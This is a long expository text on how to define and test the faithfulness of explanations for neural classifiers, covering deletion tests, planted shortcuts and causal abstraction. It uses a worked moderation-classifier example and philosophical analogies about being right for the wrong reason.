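The selector can also base its classification on one word and pass a different one to the predictor. In an invented example, a reviewer finds a film about the history of Iran interesting but is disappointed that it is so short. The selector has learned to imitate the words that people choose as reasons, and also that "Iran" tends to appear in negative reviews. It classifies the review as negative because of "Iran", then selects "disappointed", and the predictor outputs "negative". Changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" would have reversed the output, even though the predictor received only "disappointed".

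Jacovi and Goldberg trace both failures to a gap in the usual definition of faithfulness. People who see a few highlighted words read a causal story into them. They may assume that the model summarized the text and then decided from the summary, or that it decided first and then picked out supporting evidence. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore require both that the explanation describe the model's steps accurately and that the model behave as people will assume from the explanation. If the part of a model that selects the words has already made the decision, the model isn't deciding from a summary, even though it selects the words first.

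Their remedy is to have the model predict from the whole text before it selects any words. The model then checks that the selected words alone would lead it to the same prediction. People can therefore trust that those words are enough to support the prediction, though other parts of the text may also have influenced it. The procedure doesn't reduce accuracy, because the prediction comes from the whole text. Models that select words first usually make more errors than comparable models that read everything, and in one case made about three times as many.

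On the film review, this procedure could still show "disappointed" and never mention "Iran". A further step may catch the omission. It searches for a part of the text that the model would label differently, then for the smallest addition that restores the original label. If the model labelled the review positive without "Iran", the addition would be "Iran". Jacovi and Goldberg ran this step on a business story about faulty Siemens phones, which a model had filed under science and technology. From the body alone, the model would have labelled the story "business". Adding only the word "Siemens" from the headline restored the original label.

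Madsen and colleagues argue that neither building readable networks nor explaining finished models has had much success. Networks that are supposed to be readable are often only partly so, and companies prefer general-purpose models. Researchers who explain finished models keep proposing methods that others then debunk.

One way to make faithfulness easier to measure is to change how an ordinary model is trained. Deleting words to test an attribution usually produces broken text unlike anything in the training data, and the prediction may change for that reason alone. If the training data include texts with missing words, the model can handle them, and a program can search for the attribution that scores best on the deletion test. Researchers have done this with RoBERTa, a general-purpose language model, without changing its design. This training makes the test more reliable, but the result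 still depends on whether deleting words is a good way to find a model's reasons.

### Degrees of faithfulness

In their earlier paper, Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that any method will be strictly faithful. An explanation is simpler than the process it describes, so it will go wrong on some inputs, and a determined critic can find them. They want researchers to develop ways to tell when a method is faithful enough to be useful. A method might be faithful enough for film reviews but not for answering questions, or for some inputs but not others.

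Rudin objects that if an explanatory model agrees with the original 90 percent of the time, a tenth of its explanations are wrong, and a user who can't tell which ones has no reason to trust any of them. Measuring faithfulness for each input would solve this only if the measurement could identify the wrong explanations.

*Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz, 2022) proposes two measures of how faithful an explanation is. If a program labels a landscape photograph "savannah" and gives the explanation "contains a zebra", sufficiency is the share of all photographs with zebras that the program labels "savannah". If it does so for 90 out of 100, the score is 0.9. Consistency is the share labeled "savannah" among only the photographs for which the program gave the zebra explanation.

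Both scores depend on which photographs the program is given. As Dasgupta and colleagues point out, an explanation of an animal recognizer can reasonably leave out marsupials in North America but not in Australia. The scale also measures only how well the explanation predicts the labels, so Rudin's false rule about race would score well if race predicted the verdicts well.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) accepts that faithfulness comes in degrees, but argues that any check of it must be one an explanation can fail. For example, if a method gives the same explanation after someone replaces the model's internal numbers with random ones, the method has explained nothing about the model.

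*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) raises the question of whether a rationale means that the prediction depends on the chosen words or that those words are enough to produce it. This has to be settled before faithfulness can be measured. For example, a classifier might label the comment "I will find where you live and I will hurt you" as "threat", and might do the same if given either half alone. A rationale that highlights the first half is then right if it means that those words are enough, but wrong if it means that the prediction depends on them, because the second half alone would produce the same label.

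Shanklin and colleagues conclude that people must choose the meaning, and with it the scale, to suit the use. American lenders who refuse credit, for example, must give reasons that accurately describe the factors they considered or scored. The researchers examined a procedure that staff at the bank Wells Fargo had proposed for choosing those reasons. They found that the legal setting justified some of the procedure's design choices and left others open.

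## Tests of faithfulness and why they disagree

Highlighting words as the rationale for a prediction can mean that they were enough for the prediction, or that the prediction depended on them. *ERASER* (2019), a set of seven datasets for comparing models that give rationales, introduced a test for each meaning but still called measuring faithfulness "a topic ripe for additional research". Researchers have since proposed many more tests, which often disagree.

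### Three formulas

Both tests delete part of the input and record how the model's score changes. Here x is the full input, R is the rationale, and s(x) is the probability that the model gives to the label it predicted for x. For a shortened input, s is still the probability of that same label.

- sufficiency = s(x) − s(R alone)
- comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R)

If the rationale is enough to support the prediction, the score should hold up when the model sees only R, so lower sufficiency is better. If the prediction depends on the rationale, deleting R should reduce the score, so higher comprehensiveness is better. (Dasgupta and colleagues use "sufficiency" for a different quantity, a share of inputs, for which higher is better.)

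Infidelity is a test for feature attributions. It comes from *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019), and Shanklin and colleagues write it as follows:

- infidelity = the average, over changes I, of (φ·I − [s(x) − s(x − I)])²

Here φ is the list of attributions, one for each part of the input. I is a change to the input, which the tester draws from a chosen set, and x − I is the input after that change. Multiplying each attribution by the change in its part of the input and adding up the results gives φ·I, the drop in score that the attributions predict. The square brackets contain the actual drop, so lower infidelity means the attributions predict it better.

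Suppose a moderation classifier is given the comment "Damn it @sam, I will find where you live and I will hurt you." Its score for "breaks the rules" is 0.6 if the comment contains cue A ("find where you live"), cue B ("hurt you") or both, plus 0.4 if it contains cue C ("damn"). This comment contains all three cues, so the score is 1.

If the rationale is A, the score on A alone is 0.6, so sufficiency is 0.4. Deleting A leaves B and C, which still score 1, so comprehensiveness is 0. If the rationale is C, sufficiency is 0.6 and comprehensiveness is 0.4. A is therefore the better explanation by sufficiency, and C is better by comprehensiveness.

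| Rationale | Score on rationale alone | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Score without rationale | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| A and B | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| A and C | 1.0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| "@sam" | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |

Both tests are correct. By itself, A is stronger evidence than C, and deleting A doesn't change the score. No rationale in the table does worse than "@sam" on either test, which is reassuring because the name has no effect on the score. But A and "@sam" both get 0 on comprehensiveness, so that test doesn't distinguish a redundant cue from an irrelevant one.

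Infidelity can even rank the same two sets of attributions differently, depending on how many cues the tester deletes at a time. If each cue is coded as 1 when it is present, deleting it changes that part of the input by 1. Deleting A or B alone causes no drop and deleting C causes a drop of 0.4, so the attributions 0, 0 and 0.4 perfectly predict the effect of deleting any one cue, although they assign nothing to either threat. Shapley attributions, which split the shared 0.6 equally between A and B, are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. They do worse on single deletions but better when the tester deletes two cues at a time, because deleting both threats causes a drop of 0.6 and the first set predicts none.

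| Attributions to A, B and C | Infidelity, deleting one cue | Infidelity, deleting two cues |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0.4 | 0 | 0.12 |
| 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

### Choices that the word "faithful" leaves open

Shanklin and colleagues begin with a similar puzzle. They built a classifier with four inputs and compared three attributions for one of its predictions, treating the two highest-scoring inputs in each as the rationale. One attribution did best on infidelity, a second on sufficiency and the third on comprehensiveness.

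They then rewrote eight published tests in a common form to find out where they differed. A test's designer must choose which altered inputs to compare with the original, what change in the model's score counts in the explanation's favor, and how to combine the results into one number. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness differ in the inputs they compare and in whether a drop in score is good or bad. The two versions of infidelity in the example share a formula and differ only in the altered inputs they compare. How the results are combined also matters, because an average can hide a few inputs on which the explanation fails badly.

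Shanklin and colleagues argue that tests of faithfulness can disagree without any of them being wrong, because each correctly measures a different quantity, and that a better test therefore wouldn't settle the disagreement. Faithfulness is a kind of accuracy, and only a definite claim can be accurate. A highlighted phrase isn't a definite claim until somebody says how to interpret the highlighting.

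To justify one reading over another, Shanklin and colleagues point to the form of the explanation and what it explains, any rules about what it must disclose, and the purpose of disclosing it. Suppose the website in the example removes comments that score above 0.5. Sufficiency suits a moderator who has to show that the comment broke a rule, because A is enough by itself and the moderator can quote it. The user who wants to repost the comment is better served by comprehensiveness, because removing A alone leaves the score at 1 and the user needs to know that both threats have to go.

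Subhash and colleagues make a related distinction between false positives and omissions. A patient who wants to reduce a cardiac risk score needs a list of only those factors that would change the score if the patient acted on them. A scientist who uses a model to look for protein interactions may prefer a list with some false leads, which an expert can weed out, to one that misses a discovery. The same explanation could therefore be good enough for the scientist but useless to the patient.

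Shanklin and colleagues analyze attributions and rationales, but not written reasons. In their case study on credit-denial notices, they justify only the choice of comparisons and leave the other choices to future work. They also consider only tests that compare a fixed model's scores on original and altered inputs. They mention another view, that an explanation is faithful if the model's internal computation runs through it, but no test in their framework can check that. This weakens their argument that the tests share one idea of accuracy, since their framework includes only tests based on the model's scores.

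### When deletion creates strange inputs

Deletion tests can also give misleading scores because removing words can break the text. With A removed, the comment reads "Damn it @sam, I will and I will hurt you." If the bad grammar alone lowers the classifier's score by 0.2, A gets a comprehensiveness of 0.2, even though B still provides all the support that A did. Blanking out part of a photograph can cause the same error, because the model may react to the blank patch.

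One remedy is to retrain the model. ROAR, which Shanklin and colleagues cite as a test outside their framework, removes the features that an explanation ranks highest and trains a new model on what remains. Inputs with gaps then match the new model's training data. If accuracy falls sharply, the removed features carried information about the label.

But retraining produces a different model from the one that needed explaining. Suppose the original classifier relied on A, and B nearly always appears in the same comments. After the developer removes A everywhere, the new classifier can learn to use B and do just as well, which would make a faithful explanation look like a failure. Retraining can also mislead if the pattern of gaps reveals the label, a worry that also applies to the experiment by Carter and colleagues with 5 percent of the pixels. ROAR is better suited to finding which features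 contain useful information than which ones a particular model used.

Researchers can also run a randomization check, which replaces the network's weights with random numbers to see whether the explanation changes. Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023), in *Right for the Wrong Reason*, cite work by Adebayo and colleagues in which common methods based on gradients failed basic checks of this kind. Gradients measure how sensitive the output is to small changes in the input. A method that passes may still be unfaithful, because an explanation can change with the network and be wrong both times.

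### Tests with a known answer

Sun and colleagues avoided some of these problems by planting shortcuts, as Ross and colleagues had done with grey patches. They trained classifiers to detect an enlarged heart in chest X-rays, after adding one of three marks to some of the positive images. The marks imitated real faults: a hospital tag in the lower left corner, bright vertical lines, and a slanting obstruction across the lower part of the image. The share of positive images with a mark ranged from 0 to 100 percent. Test images had marks in the same proportion, so the classifiers' scores rose as they came to rely on the marks. When every positive training image had a mark, the scores were almost perfect.

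To test whether an explanation exposed a mark, the researchers calculated how much of the mark fell within the 10 percent of pixels with the highest attributions. They also compared the explanations for each image with and without the mark, since these explanations should differ if the mark influenced the prediction. They used only images on which the mark changed the classifier's prediction, so they knew that it had influenced each prediction. Removing a planted mark also restores a real X-ray, whereas deleting part of an image leaves a hole.

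They tested five methods on a standard neural network. They also tested Attri-Net, a classifier that draws a map for each disease and then predicts from the map. Attri-Net and SHAP, which estimates Shapley attributions for patches of the image, did best. SHAP found the small tags very well but the bright lines poorly. Guided Backpropagation, a gradient method, highlighted the marked area about as much whether or not the classifier had learned to rely on it.

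Attri-Net's good result supports Rudin's case for readable models, but Attri-Net explained its own predictions, while the other methods explained those of a different network. SHAP tended to highlight only the mark and Attri-Net also highlighted signs of the disease, perhaps because the two classifiers relied on different things. The researchers didn't penalize highlights outside the mark, so their sensitivity measure can detect when an explanation omits a known cause, but not when it adds a false one.

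Earlier results were also mixed. According to Sun and colleagues, Adebayo and colleagues found that many methods could expose misleading backgrounds in pictures of birds and dogs. In a later study, the same group found four gradient methods ineffective at exposing shortcuts in X-rays of hands and knees. A method's success with one planted mark is therefore weak evidence that it will find a different shortcut, especially one that nobody suspects.

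Researchers can also check a faithfulness test by running it on deliberately bad explanations. *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI* (2022) does this for models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. A program that writes explanations normally receives both sentences and the model's label. The researchers gave it only one of the three, so it might have to explain a label it hadn't seen. A good test should score these explanations lower than ones written with all three. The researchers caution that explanations written with all the information may be unfaithful too, so the comparison can expose a bad test but can't prove that a test is good.

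More recently, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, planted two whole procedures in small language models by training them to follow a cue in the prompt. With one cue, the model had to copy an answer from earlier in the prompt, and with the other, it had to ignore the prompt and use a pair it had memorized. The researchers switched off parts of the models and confirmed in six of them that the two procedures relied on different parts. Their usual method for finding circuits, the parts of a network that carry out a particular behavior, then detected the difference.

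### Redundant cues and equally accurate models

Testing an explanation against a planted answer means assuming there is one answer to find, which is not obvious for the comment with two threats. Either threat alone was enough for 0.6, so neither was necessary. The accurate explanation is "A or B", but highlighting can't show "or", so a reader who sees both phrases highlighted may conclude that the classifier needed both. Some of the apparent conflict between explanations therefore comes from their form, and would disappear if they were written as one-sentence rules.

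Two programs can return the same score for every possible comment but work differently inside. One might look for A and check for B only if A is missing, while the other always checks for both. On this comment the first program never checks for B, so A is the real reason and B played no part. No test that only compares scores can distinguish the two programs. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) make this objection to LIME, a popular method that fits a simple model to a classifier's behavior on similar inputs. LIME's developers consider it an advantage that it gives the same explanation for any two models that behave identically.

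Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that two models can behave the same way although one relies on sound reasoning and the other on brittle shortcuts. Many separately trained classifiers may therefore fit one dataset equally well for different reasons, but this doesn't show that any one of them lacks definite reasons of its own. An explanation applies to a particular model, so a developer who replaces the classifier has to check the explanations again, even if the new one predicts all the same labels.

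Lee and colleagues also describe an ambiguity within a single model. A program that translates English into Spanish might be trained on sentences in which every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. If one neuron makes the program choose the masculine "el", then "this neuron detects doctors" and "this neuron detects men" are equally accurate descriptions on the training data. The difference matters because a program that infers gender from profession may be biased, while one that has detected a man in the sentence is translating correctly.

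### Intervening inside the network

Causal abstraction is a way to test explanations of what happens between a network's input and output. The researcher writes the explanation as a simple algorithm and specifies which parts of the network correspond to each step. The researcher then changes a step in the algorithm, makes the corresponding change in the network, and checks whether the two outputs still match. The explanation is faithful at its own level of detail to the extent that the outputs match.

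Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a task about four shapes. The answer is "true" if the first two shapes match and the last two match, or if neither pair matches. The algorithm checks the first pair, checks the second pair, and then checks whether those two results agree. Consider these two inputs:

| Input | First pair matches? | Second pair matches? | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| triangle, triangle, triangle, square | Yes | No | False |
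| square, triangle, triangle, triangle | No | Yes | False |

Suppose the researcher runs the algorithm on the upper input but replaces its result for the first pair with the result from the lower input. Both results are now "no", so the algorithm answers "true", although the correct answer for each input is "false". If a group of four neurons holds the network's result for the first pair, copying their values from the lower input's run into the upper input's run should make the network answer "true" as well. This swap is called an interchange intervention, and the share of swaps on which the network's output matches the algorithm's is the interchange intervention accuracy.

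Geiger and colleagues set a small network's numbers by hand to follow the algorithm, and verified that it matched on every swap. Each swap combines one input with results for the two pairs taken from two others. Three possible shapes give 81 inputs, and therefore 81³, or 531,441, swaps. As with a planted tag, the researchers knew the correct answer in advance, in this case because they had planted the entire procedure.

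Unlike deletion, the test can distinguish networks that produce the same outputs in different ways. It also makes the explanation's level of detail explicit. Geiger and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo, in which a bird trained to peck at anything red pecks at a crimson target. "It pecked because the target was crimson" wrongly suggests that the bird would not have pecked at a scarlet one. "Because the target was red" is less detailed and is the better explanation.

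Causal abstraction still requires the kinds of choices that Shanklin and colleagues identified. To measure an imperfect match, a researcher has to choose which interventions to make, how to compare the outputs and how to summarize the results. A high average may hide a group of inputs on which the explanation fails. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) therefore divide the inputs into those on which an explanation works and those on which it doesn't, then look for a distinction that the explanation has missed. On a small logic task, they built a full explanation from scratch by repeating this process.

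### Several explanations that pass

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether only one explanation can pass strict tests of this kind. They trained tiny networks on logic functions so that they could list and check the possible explanations. One function, XOR, gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A program could compute it as "at least one, but not both" or "the first without the second, or the second without the first".

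For one network with two hidden layers of three neurons, the researchers tried two candidate algorithms and found 159 ways to match them to the network with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including at least one for each algorithm. Starting from the network instead, they found 85 circuits that computed XOR without the rest of the network, and the steps in each could be interpreted consistently in about 536 ways on average. When they widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one interpretation. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number of interpretations, but adding functions beyond about four did not reduce it further.

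These counts exaggerate the disagreement about reasons, because Méloux and colleagues treat two explanations as incompatible even if they only place the same algorithm in different neurons. Somebody who wants to know why a comment broke the rules may not care which neurons run the algorithm. But two different algorithms also passed the same test on the same network, so some of the disagreement is about more than location.

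Makou and colleagues found in larger models that explanations can look different without disagreeing. They studied a copying task in five language models with between 70 million and 1.4 billion parameters. They extracted 75 circuits, using common words for some and rare words for others, and the circuits had different connections. But connections found with one group of words also helped with the others, and in all but the smallest model a shared core recovered at least 99 percent of the circuits' performance. Even repeated runs on similar words gave different circuits. They conclude that a difference in structure isn't enough to show a difference in mechanism, though they didn't look for differences at finer levels, such as individual features inside a component.

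Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, raise a more serious difficulty. A step in an algorithm rarely corresponds to a few neurons, so researchers first translate the network's internal numbers into a new set of the same size. They usually allow only linear translations, which amount to rotating the numbers. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this limit, and Sutter and colleagues proved that without it, under fairly mild assumptions, any network that solves a task matches any algorithm for that task. This is because the internal numbers still contain all the information in the input, so a flexible enough translation can perform the algorithm's computation itself.

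They confirmed this with a randomization check. The task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". Language models with random weights can't do this, but with a flexible translation they still reached 100 percent interchange intervention accuracy for an algorithm that tracks the order of the names. With linear translations, accuracy was nearly perfect only once the model had finished training.

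That result favors linear translations, but it doesn't establish that networks store information linearly. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that networks store some of it nonlinearly. Researchers may therefore miss the real procedure if they allow only linear translations, but they can find a procedure that isn't there if they allow any translation.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) replies that the missing requirement is generalization. A successful match seems to be enough to explain one fixed behavior of one network, but an explanation of an ability should also hold in new cases. People judge a child's arithmetic this way, and if the child fails on new sums, they conclude that the original test didn't measure the ability. Sutter and colleagues partly concede this, since their proof guarantees that a translation exists, but not that anyone could learn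 it from limited data or that it would work on new inputs. Yet their random models passed on held-out test examples, so the new cases have to differ from the old ones in more than the names.

Generalization can rule out some explanations and still leave more than one. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that every circuit is trivially a faithful interpretation of itself, and that changing the level of detail produces others. "The comment contains a threat" and "the comment contains 'find where you live' or 'hurt you'" can both be true of the classifier with three cues, if those are the only threats in the comments it scores. But it gives "I will burn your house down" a score of 0, which only the more detailed explanation predicts.

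## What follows when the coarse category is right and the fine category wrong

In the invented test of 100 comments, the moderation classifier labeled four threats "breaks the rules: insult". It was right that the comments broke the rules and wrong about which rule. Someone who objects to these results could argue as follows:

- The fine category is the classifier's reason for the coarse one. It flagged each comment because it took the comment for an insult.
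- The fine category is wrong, because the comment is a threat.
- A correct answer that rests on a mistake is right for the wrong reason, so these flags are right for the wrong reason.
- A classifier that is right for the wrong reasons is not interpretable.

Kirk and colleagues offered fine categories as explanations, partly to help users challenge moderation mistakes, but their contest did not require the fine label to be the reason for the coarse one. Detecting sexist posts and sorting them into finer categories were separate tasks. The sorting tasks contained only posts that people had already judged sexist, so a system that only sorted posts never had to decide whether they were sexist. The organizers staggered the release of the test posts because a post's presence in the sorting tasks revealed the answer to the detection task.

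### Where the coarse label comes from

Suppose the classifier receives the comment "@sam Keep posting, damn it, and I will find where you live." It gives "no violation" a probability of 0.25, "insult" 0.30, "threat" 0.25 and "harassment" 0.20. In a summing design, the program adds the probabilities of the three violations to get 0.75 for "breaks the rules", then displays the most probable violation, "insult", even though it accounts for less than half of that total.

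If a developer removes "insult" and applies the softmax to the remaining scores, the other labels keep their proportions. The probability of a violation becomes 0.45 / 0.70, or 0.64, so the flag stands. Removing "threat" instead gives 0.50 / 0.75, or 0.67. The program allows the comment only if the developer removes both labels, because the probability then falls to 0.20 / 0.45, or 0.44. In this design the fine scores produce the coarse score, but the flag does not depend on the particular label the moderator sees.

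Other ways of turning fine scores into a verdict give the top label more influence. A flat classifier that picks the most probable label would also choose "insult" here. Without that label, "threat" would tie with "no violation", so the flag depends on the mistake. Adding probabilities makes sense only if the labels exclude each other, as the finest categories in Kirk and colleagues' taxonomy are meant to. If a comment can be both a threat and an insult, a program may instead flag it when any one label passes a cut-off. With the same four numbers and a cut-off of 0.28, only "insult" passes, so the wrong fine category is the only reason for the flag.

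A top-down design settles the coarse label before the fine one. Hase, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable Image Recognition with Hierarchical Prototypes*, built an image classifier of this kind. Its categories form a tree, so a capuchin monkey is an animal, then a primate, then a capuchin. The probability of a path through the tree is a product, which for the comment to @sam would be:

- P(breaks the rules and insult) = P(breaks the rules) × P(insult, given that the comment breaks the rules)

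If the program gives the coarse label a probability of 0.75 and "insult" a probability of 0.40 given that label, the overall probability of "insult" is 0.30. If the conditional probabilities of "threat" and "harassment" are about 0.33 and 0.27, the program outputs the same four probabilities as the summing design. But this program computes the 0.75 first, so a developer could scramble the part that chooses the rule without changing any flags. A moderator can't tell from the probabilities alone which design produced them.

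The classifier by Hase and colleagues also uses different evidence at each level. It compares pieces of a new image with prototypes, which are pieces of training images typical of a class. Each prototype's score is log(1 + 1/(d² + ε)), where d is the distance, in the network's internal representation, between the prototype and the closest piece of the new image, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A close match with d² = 0.1 scores about 2.4, and a poor one with d² = 1 scores about 0.7.

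One set of prototypes separates vehicles from animals, and another separates ambulances from pickups and sports cars. Wheels could explain why the classifier labels an ambulance a vehicle, and sirens why it labels it an ambulance. If the classifier called it a pickup, the mistake would be in the comparison between kinds of vehicle, and the wheels would still be a good reason for "vehicle". The levels are not fully independent, because all the prototypes use the output of one shared network. Learning to recognize ambulances may change how that network represents wheels. Training on the fine categories can therefore affect coarse labels, even though the fine label of a particular image does not affect its coarse label.

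Some networks have separate outputs for the coarse and fine labels, both computed from the same internal numbers. Nothing then forces the labels to agree, and the same comment could be labeled both "allowed" and "insult". (Hase and colleagues exclude such pairs by assigning zero probability to impossible paths, such as an animal that is a truck.) Language models that moderate text often write the labels one after the other. Each word can depend only on the words before it, so if "unsafe" comes before "insult", "insult" did not cause "unsafe". Instead, "unsafe" may have influenced the choice of "insult", because the category that follows is supposed to match it. A model that writes the category first could base the verdict on it, but might not.

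| Design | How the coarse label arises | Could a wrong "insult" label have produced the flag? |
|---|---|---|
| Summing | The program adds the scores of all violations | In part: it supplies 0.30 of the 0.75 |
| Top-down | The program decides whether the comment breaks the rules, then picks the rule | No |
| Separate outputs | Two parts of a network compute the two labels | No |
| Successive words, verdict first | The model writes the verdict, then the category | No |

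### An accurate report of a mistake

Suppose the classifier flagged the comment because it mistook the threat for an insult. The label "insult" then misdescribes the comment but does give the classifier's reason for flagging it. In *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons*, Hornischer and Leitgeb draw this distinction with a triangle that connects a neural network, an interpretation of it in human terms, and reality. The network is accurate if its behavior matches reality. An interpretation is correct only if its structure matches that of reality, so it can be faithful to the network without being correct.

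In these terms, the flag is accurate, and "insult" is a faithful but incorrect interpretation. It still helps a developer, who learns that the classifier confuses threats with insults and can add more threats to the training data. A correct label can be less useful if, for example, a separate output produced "threat" while the swear word triggered the flag. A developer who relied on that label would look for the problem in the wrong place or not notice it.

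A classifier can therefore be right for the wrong reason and still be interpretable, because the fault is in the classifier, as it was with the highlighted "@sam".

A faithful report may also be vaguer than any of the fine categories. Hornischer and Leitgeb measure how strongly a reason speaks for a claim by comparing the odds of the claim before and after taking the reason into account:

- strength = ½ × log(odds after ÷ odds before)

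They use this measure to interpret the neurons of a network, but it also works for a phrase. Suppose that without "find where you live" the classifier would give "no violation" 0.85 and each of the three violations 0.05. With the phrase, it gives "no violation" 0.25, "insult" 0.30, "threat" 0.25 and the third violation 0.20, as before. The odds of a violation rise from 0.15 / 0.85 to 0.75 / 0.25, a factor of 17, and half the natural logarithm of 17 is 1.42. The same calculation gives 1.05 for "insult" and 0.92 for "threat". The phrase is therefore stronger evidence for "breaks the rules" than for any particular violation, so the classifier has detected a violation without determining which kind.

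In another comment, the phrase "you clown" might move the same starting probabilities to 0.25 for "no violation", 0.65 for "insult" and 0.05 for each of the others. Its strength is again 1.42 for a violation, but 1.78 for "insult". Here the fine category better describes what the classifier detected. Both comments would carry the label "breaks the rules: insult", and both would be flagged on a 0.75 probability of a violation.

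### Removing the evidence for the named category

A removal test can show whether a flag depended on the evidence for the displayed fine category. It has four steps:

1. Identify the words that support the displayed category, either by reading the comment or by using a feature attribution for that category's score.
2. Replace them with neutral words that keep the sentence grammatical.
3. Run the classifier again and record both labels.
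4. As a control, replace a similar number of words that have nothing to do with the category.

In the comment to @sam, "damn it" is the most likely support for "insult", because insults often contain swearing. The edited comment could read "@sam Keep posting, as usual, and I will find where you live."

| New output | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|
| "Breaks the rules: threat" | The swear word produced the wrong fine category, but the flag did not need it |
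| "Breaks the rules: insult" | Neither label needed the swear word, and the classifier may be treating the threat itself as an insult |
| "Allowed" | The flag depended on a word that the site permits |

Only a verdict of "allowed" after "damn it" is replaced clearly supports the charge that the flag was right for the wrong reason. Even then, the fine label may not have caused the flag. In a top-down classifier, the part that decides whether to flag and the part that picks the rule could both respond to swearing, so replacing "damn it" could reverse the verdict. The label "insult" would then help a moderator find the words that triggered the flag, even though the label itself had no influence on the verdict.

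A flag that survives the edit is harder to interpret, because the comment may contain redundant cues. Suppose two classifiers both flag the original comment and the version without "damn it". A developer can distinguish them by also replacing the threat with "and I will read what you write", first with the swear word in place and then without it:

| Phrase replaced | Classifier that needs the threat | Classifier for which either phrase is enough |
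|---|---|---|
| None | Flagged | Flagged |
| "damn it" | Flagged | Flagged |
| "and I will find where you live" | Allowed | Flagged |
| Both | Allowed | Allowed |

The classifier that needs only one of the two phrases to flag a comment will also flag people for harmless swearing, and removing "damn it" alone could not reveal this fault. Testing every combination soon takes a lot of computation, since ten suspect phrases give 2¹⁰, or 1,024, versions of the comment.

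The control edit matters because it is easier to disrupt a prediction than to steer it. Hornischer and Leitgeb found this when they altered neurons in a network that recognized handwritten digits with over 99 percent accuracy. For each digit, they altered the 20 neurons in one layer that counted most strongly against it. The network then never gave the correct answer for any digit except 1. When they tried to make the network classify images of other digits as a chosen digit, they succeeded about 60 percent of the time, except for 3, 4 and 9. Likewise, a flag that disappears after an edit is weaker evidence than a fine label that changes from "insult" to "threat" as the tester predicted.

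### A miscount and a stopped clock

Some flags do rest on a mistaken fine category. Whether they are correct only by luck depends on the kind of mistake, as two examples from the theory of knowledge illustrate.

The philosopher Ted Warfield imagines a speaker who counts the audience with some care, gets 53, and concludes that 100 handouts will be enough. Only 52 people are present, so the premise is false, but the speaker still seems to know that there are enough handouts. Russell (1959), in *My Philosophical Development*, describes someone who looks at a stopped clock when it happens to show the right time and believes it is going. That person has a true belief about the time but does not know what time it is.

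The difference between the cases may be whether the intermediate step responds to the facts. It can't be accuracy, because the speaker's figure is wrong and the stopped clock's is exactly right. If 150 people had come to the talk, a careful count would have come out near 150, and the speaker would have known to print more handouts. The stopped clock would have shown the same time at any hour. *Beat the (Backward) Clock* points out that a working clock that reads 4:30 would not have read 4:30 if the time had been different. On tracking theories of knowledge, which require a belief to depend on the facts in this way, looking at the working clock is a good method.

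When a classifier flags a threat but labels it an insult, the flag can still be well founded if the classifier would have allowed the comment without its hostile part. If the classifier flags everything addressed to @sam, the flag is not well founded, and even a correct "threat" label would not change that.

The size of the error also matters, but only in relation to the decision. Miscounting by one makes no difference to the speaker when the count is 53 and there are 100 handouts, but if 101 people were in the room and the speaker counted 100, somebody would go without. Similarly, confusing threats with insults never changes the flag, because both break the rules, but confusing threats with jokes does, even if a particular threat resembles a joke more than any insult.

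Philosophers disagree about whether the miscount is a case of knowledge from a false premise. Some argue that the speaker's knowledge rests on something true that the count also supports, such as that there are about 50 people in the room. Either view weakens the original argument about the classifier. If the speaker's knowledge comes from the false figure, a mistaken step can lead to a well-founded conclusion. If it comes from the vaguer truth, the exact figure was not the real reason, and "insult" may not have been the classifier's real reason either. The classifier may have flagged the comment for being hostile.

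Turri's *Knowledge From Falsehood* tested whether people think someone can know a conclusion inferred from a false belief. In one example, a fan believes that an actress's dress is blue and infers that it is not red, but the dress is green. This resembles a classifier that gets the coarse category right and the fine one wrong. People said that the fan knew the dress was not red, even though they judged the premise to be false and unknown. This is evidence about how people use the word "know", but it cannot show that a particular classifier's mistakes are harmless. That depends on what else would have changed the classifier's output.

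Philosophers also disagree about what is wrong with the stopped clock. Adrian Heathcote proposed that a person's evidence must be the very state of affairs that makes the belief true. *Showing the time* (2013) rejects this as a misunderstanding of evidence. The requirement would certainly be too strict for classifiers. A threatening phrase is good evidence of a threat, even though it occasionally appears in a harmless comment, such as a promise to find out where someone lives and bring them soup.

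### A pigeon and a scarlet target

The wrong fine category may also be harmless because the verdict never depended on a distinction that fine. Stephen Yablo's example of a bird that pecks at anything red illustrates this. In The Brains Blog's *Proportionality* (2021), the bird is a pigeon called Sophie, and she pecks at a scarlet target. According to the post, Yablo claims that "red" is a better explanation than "scarlet", and that in this case only the statement about red is true.

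Yablo's definition of screening off, in *The Seven Habits of Highly Effective Thinkers*, works much like a removal test. One possible cause screens off another from an effect if the effect would still have happened had the first occurred without the second. Being red screens off being scarlet, because Sophie would have pecked at a red target of another shade. Being colored doesn't screen off being red, because she would have ignored a green target. Yablo holds that a cause should be proportional to its effect, including enough to produce it and nothing it didn't need. Being red meets this condition, while being scarlet is too specific and being colored is too general.

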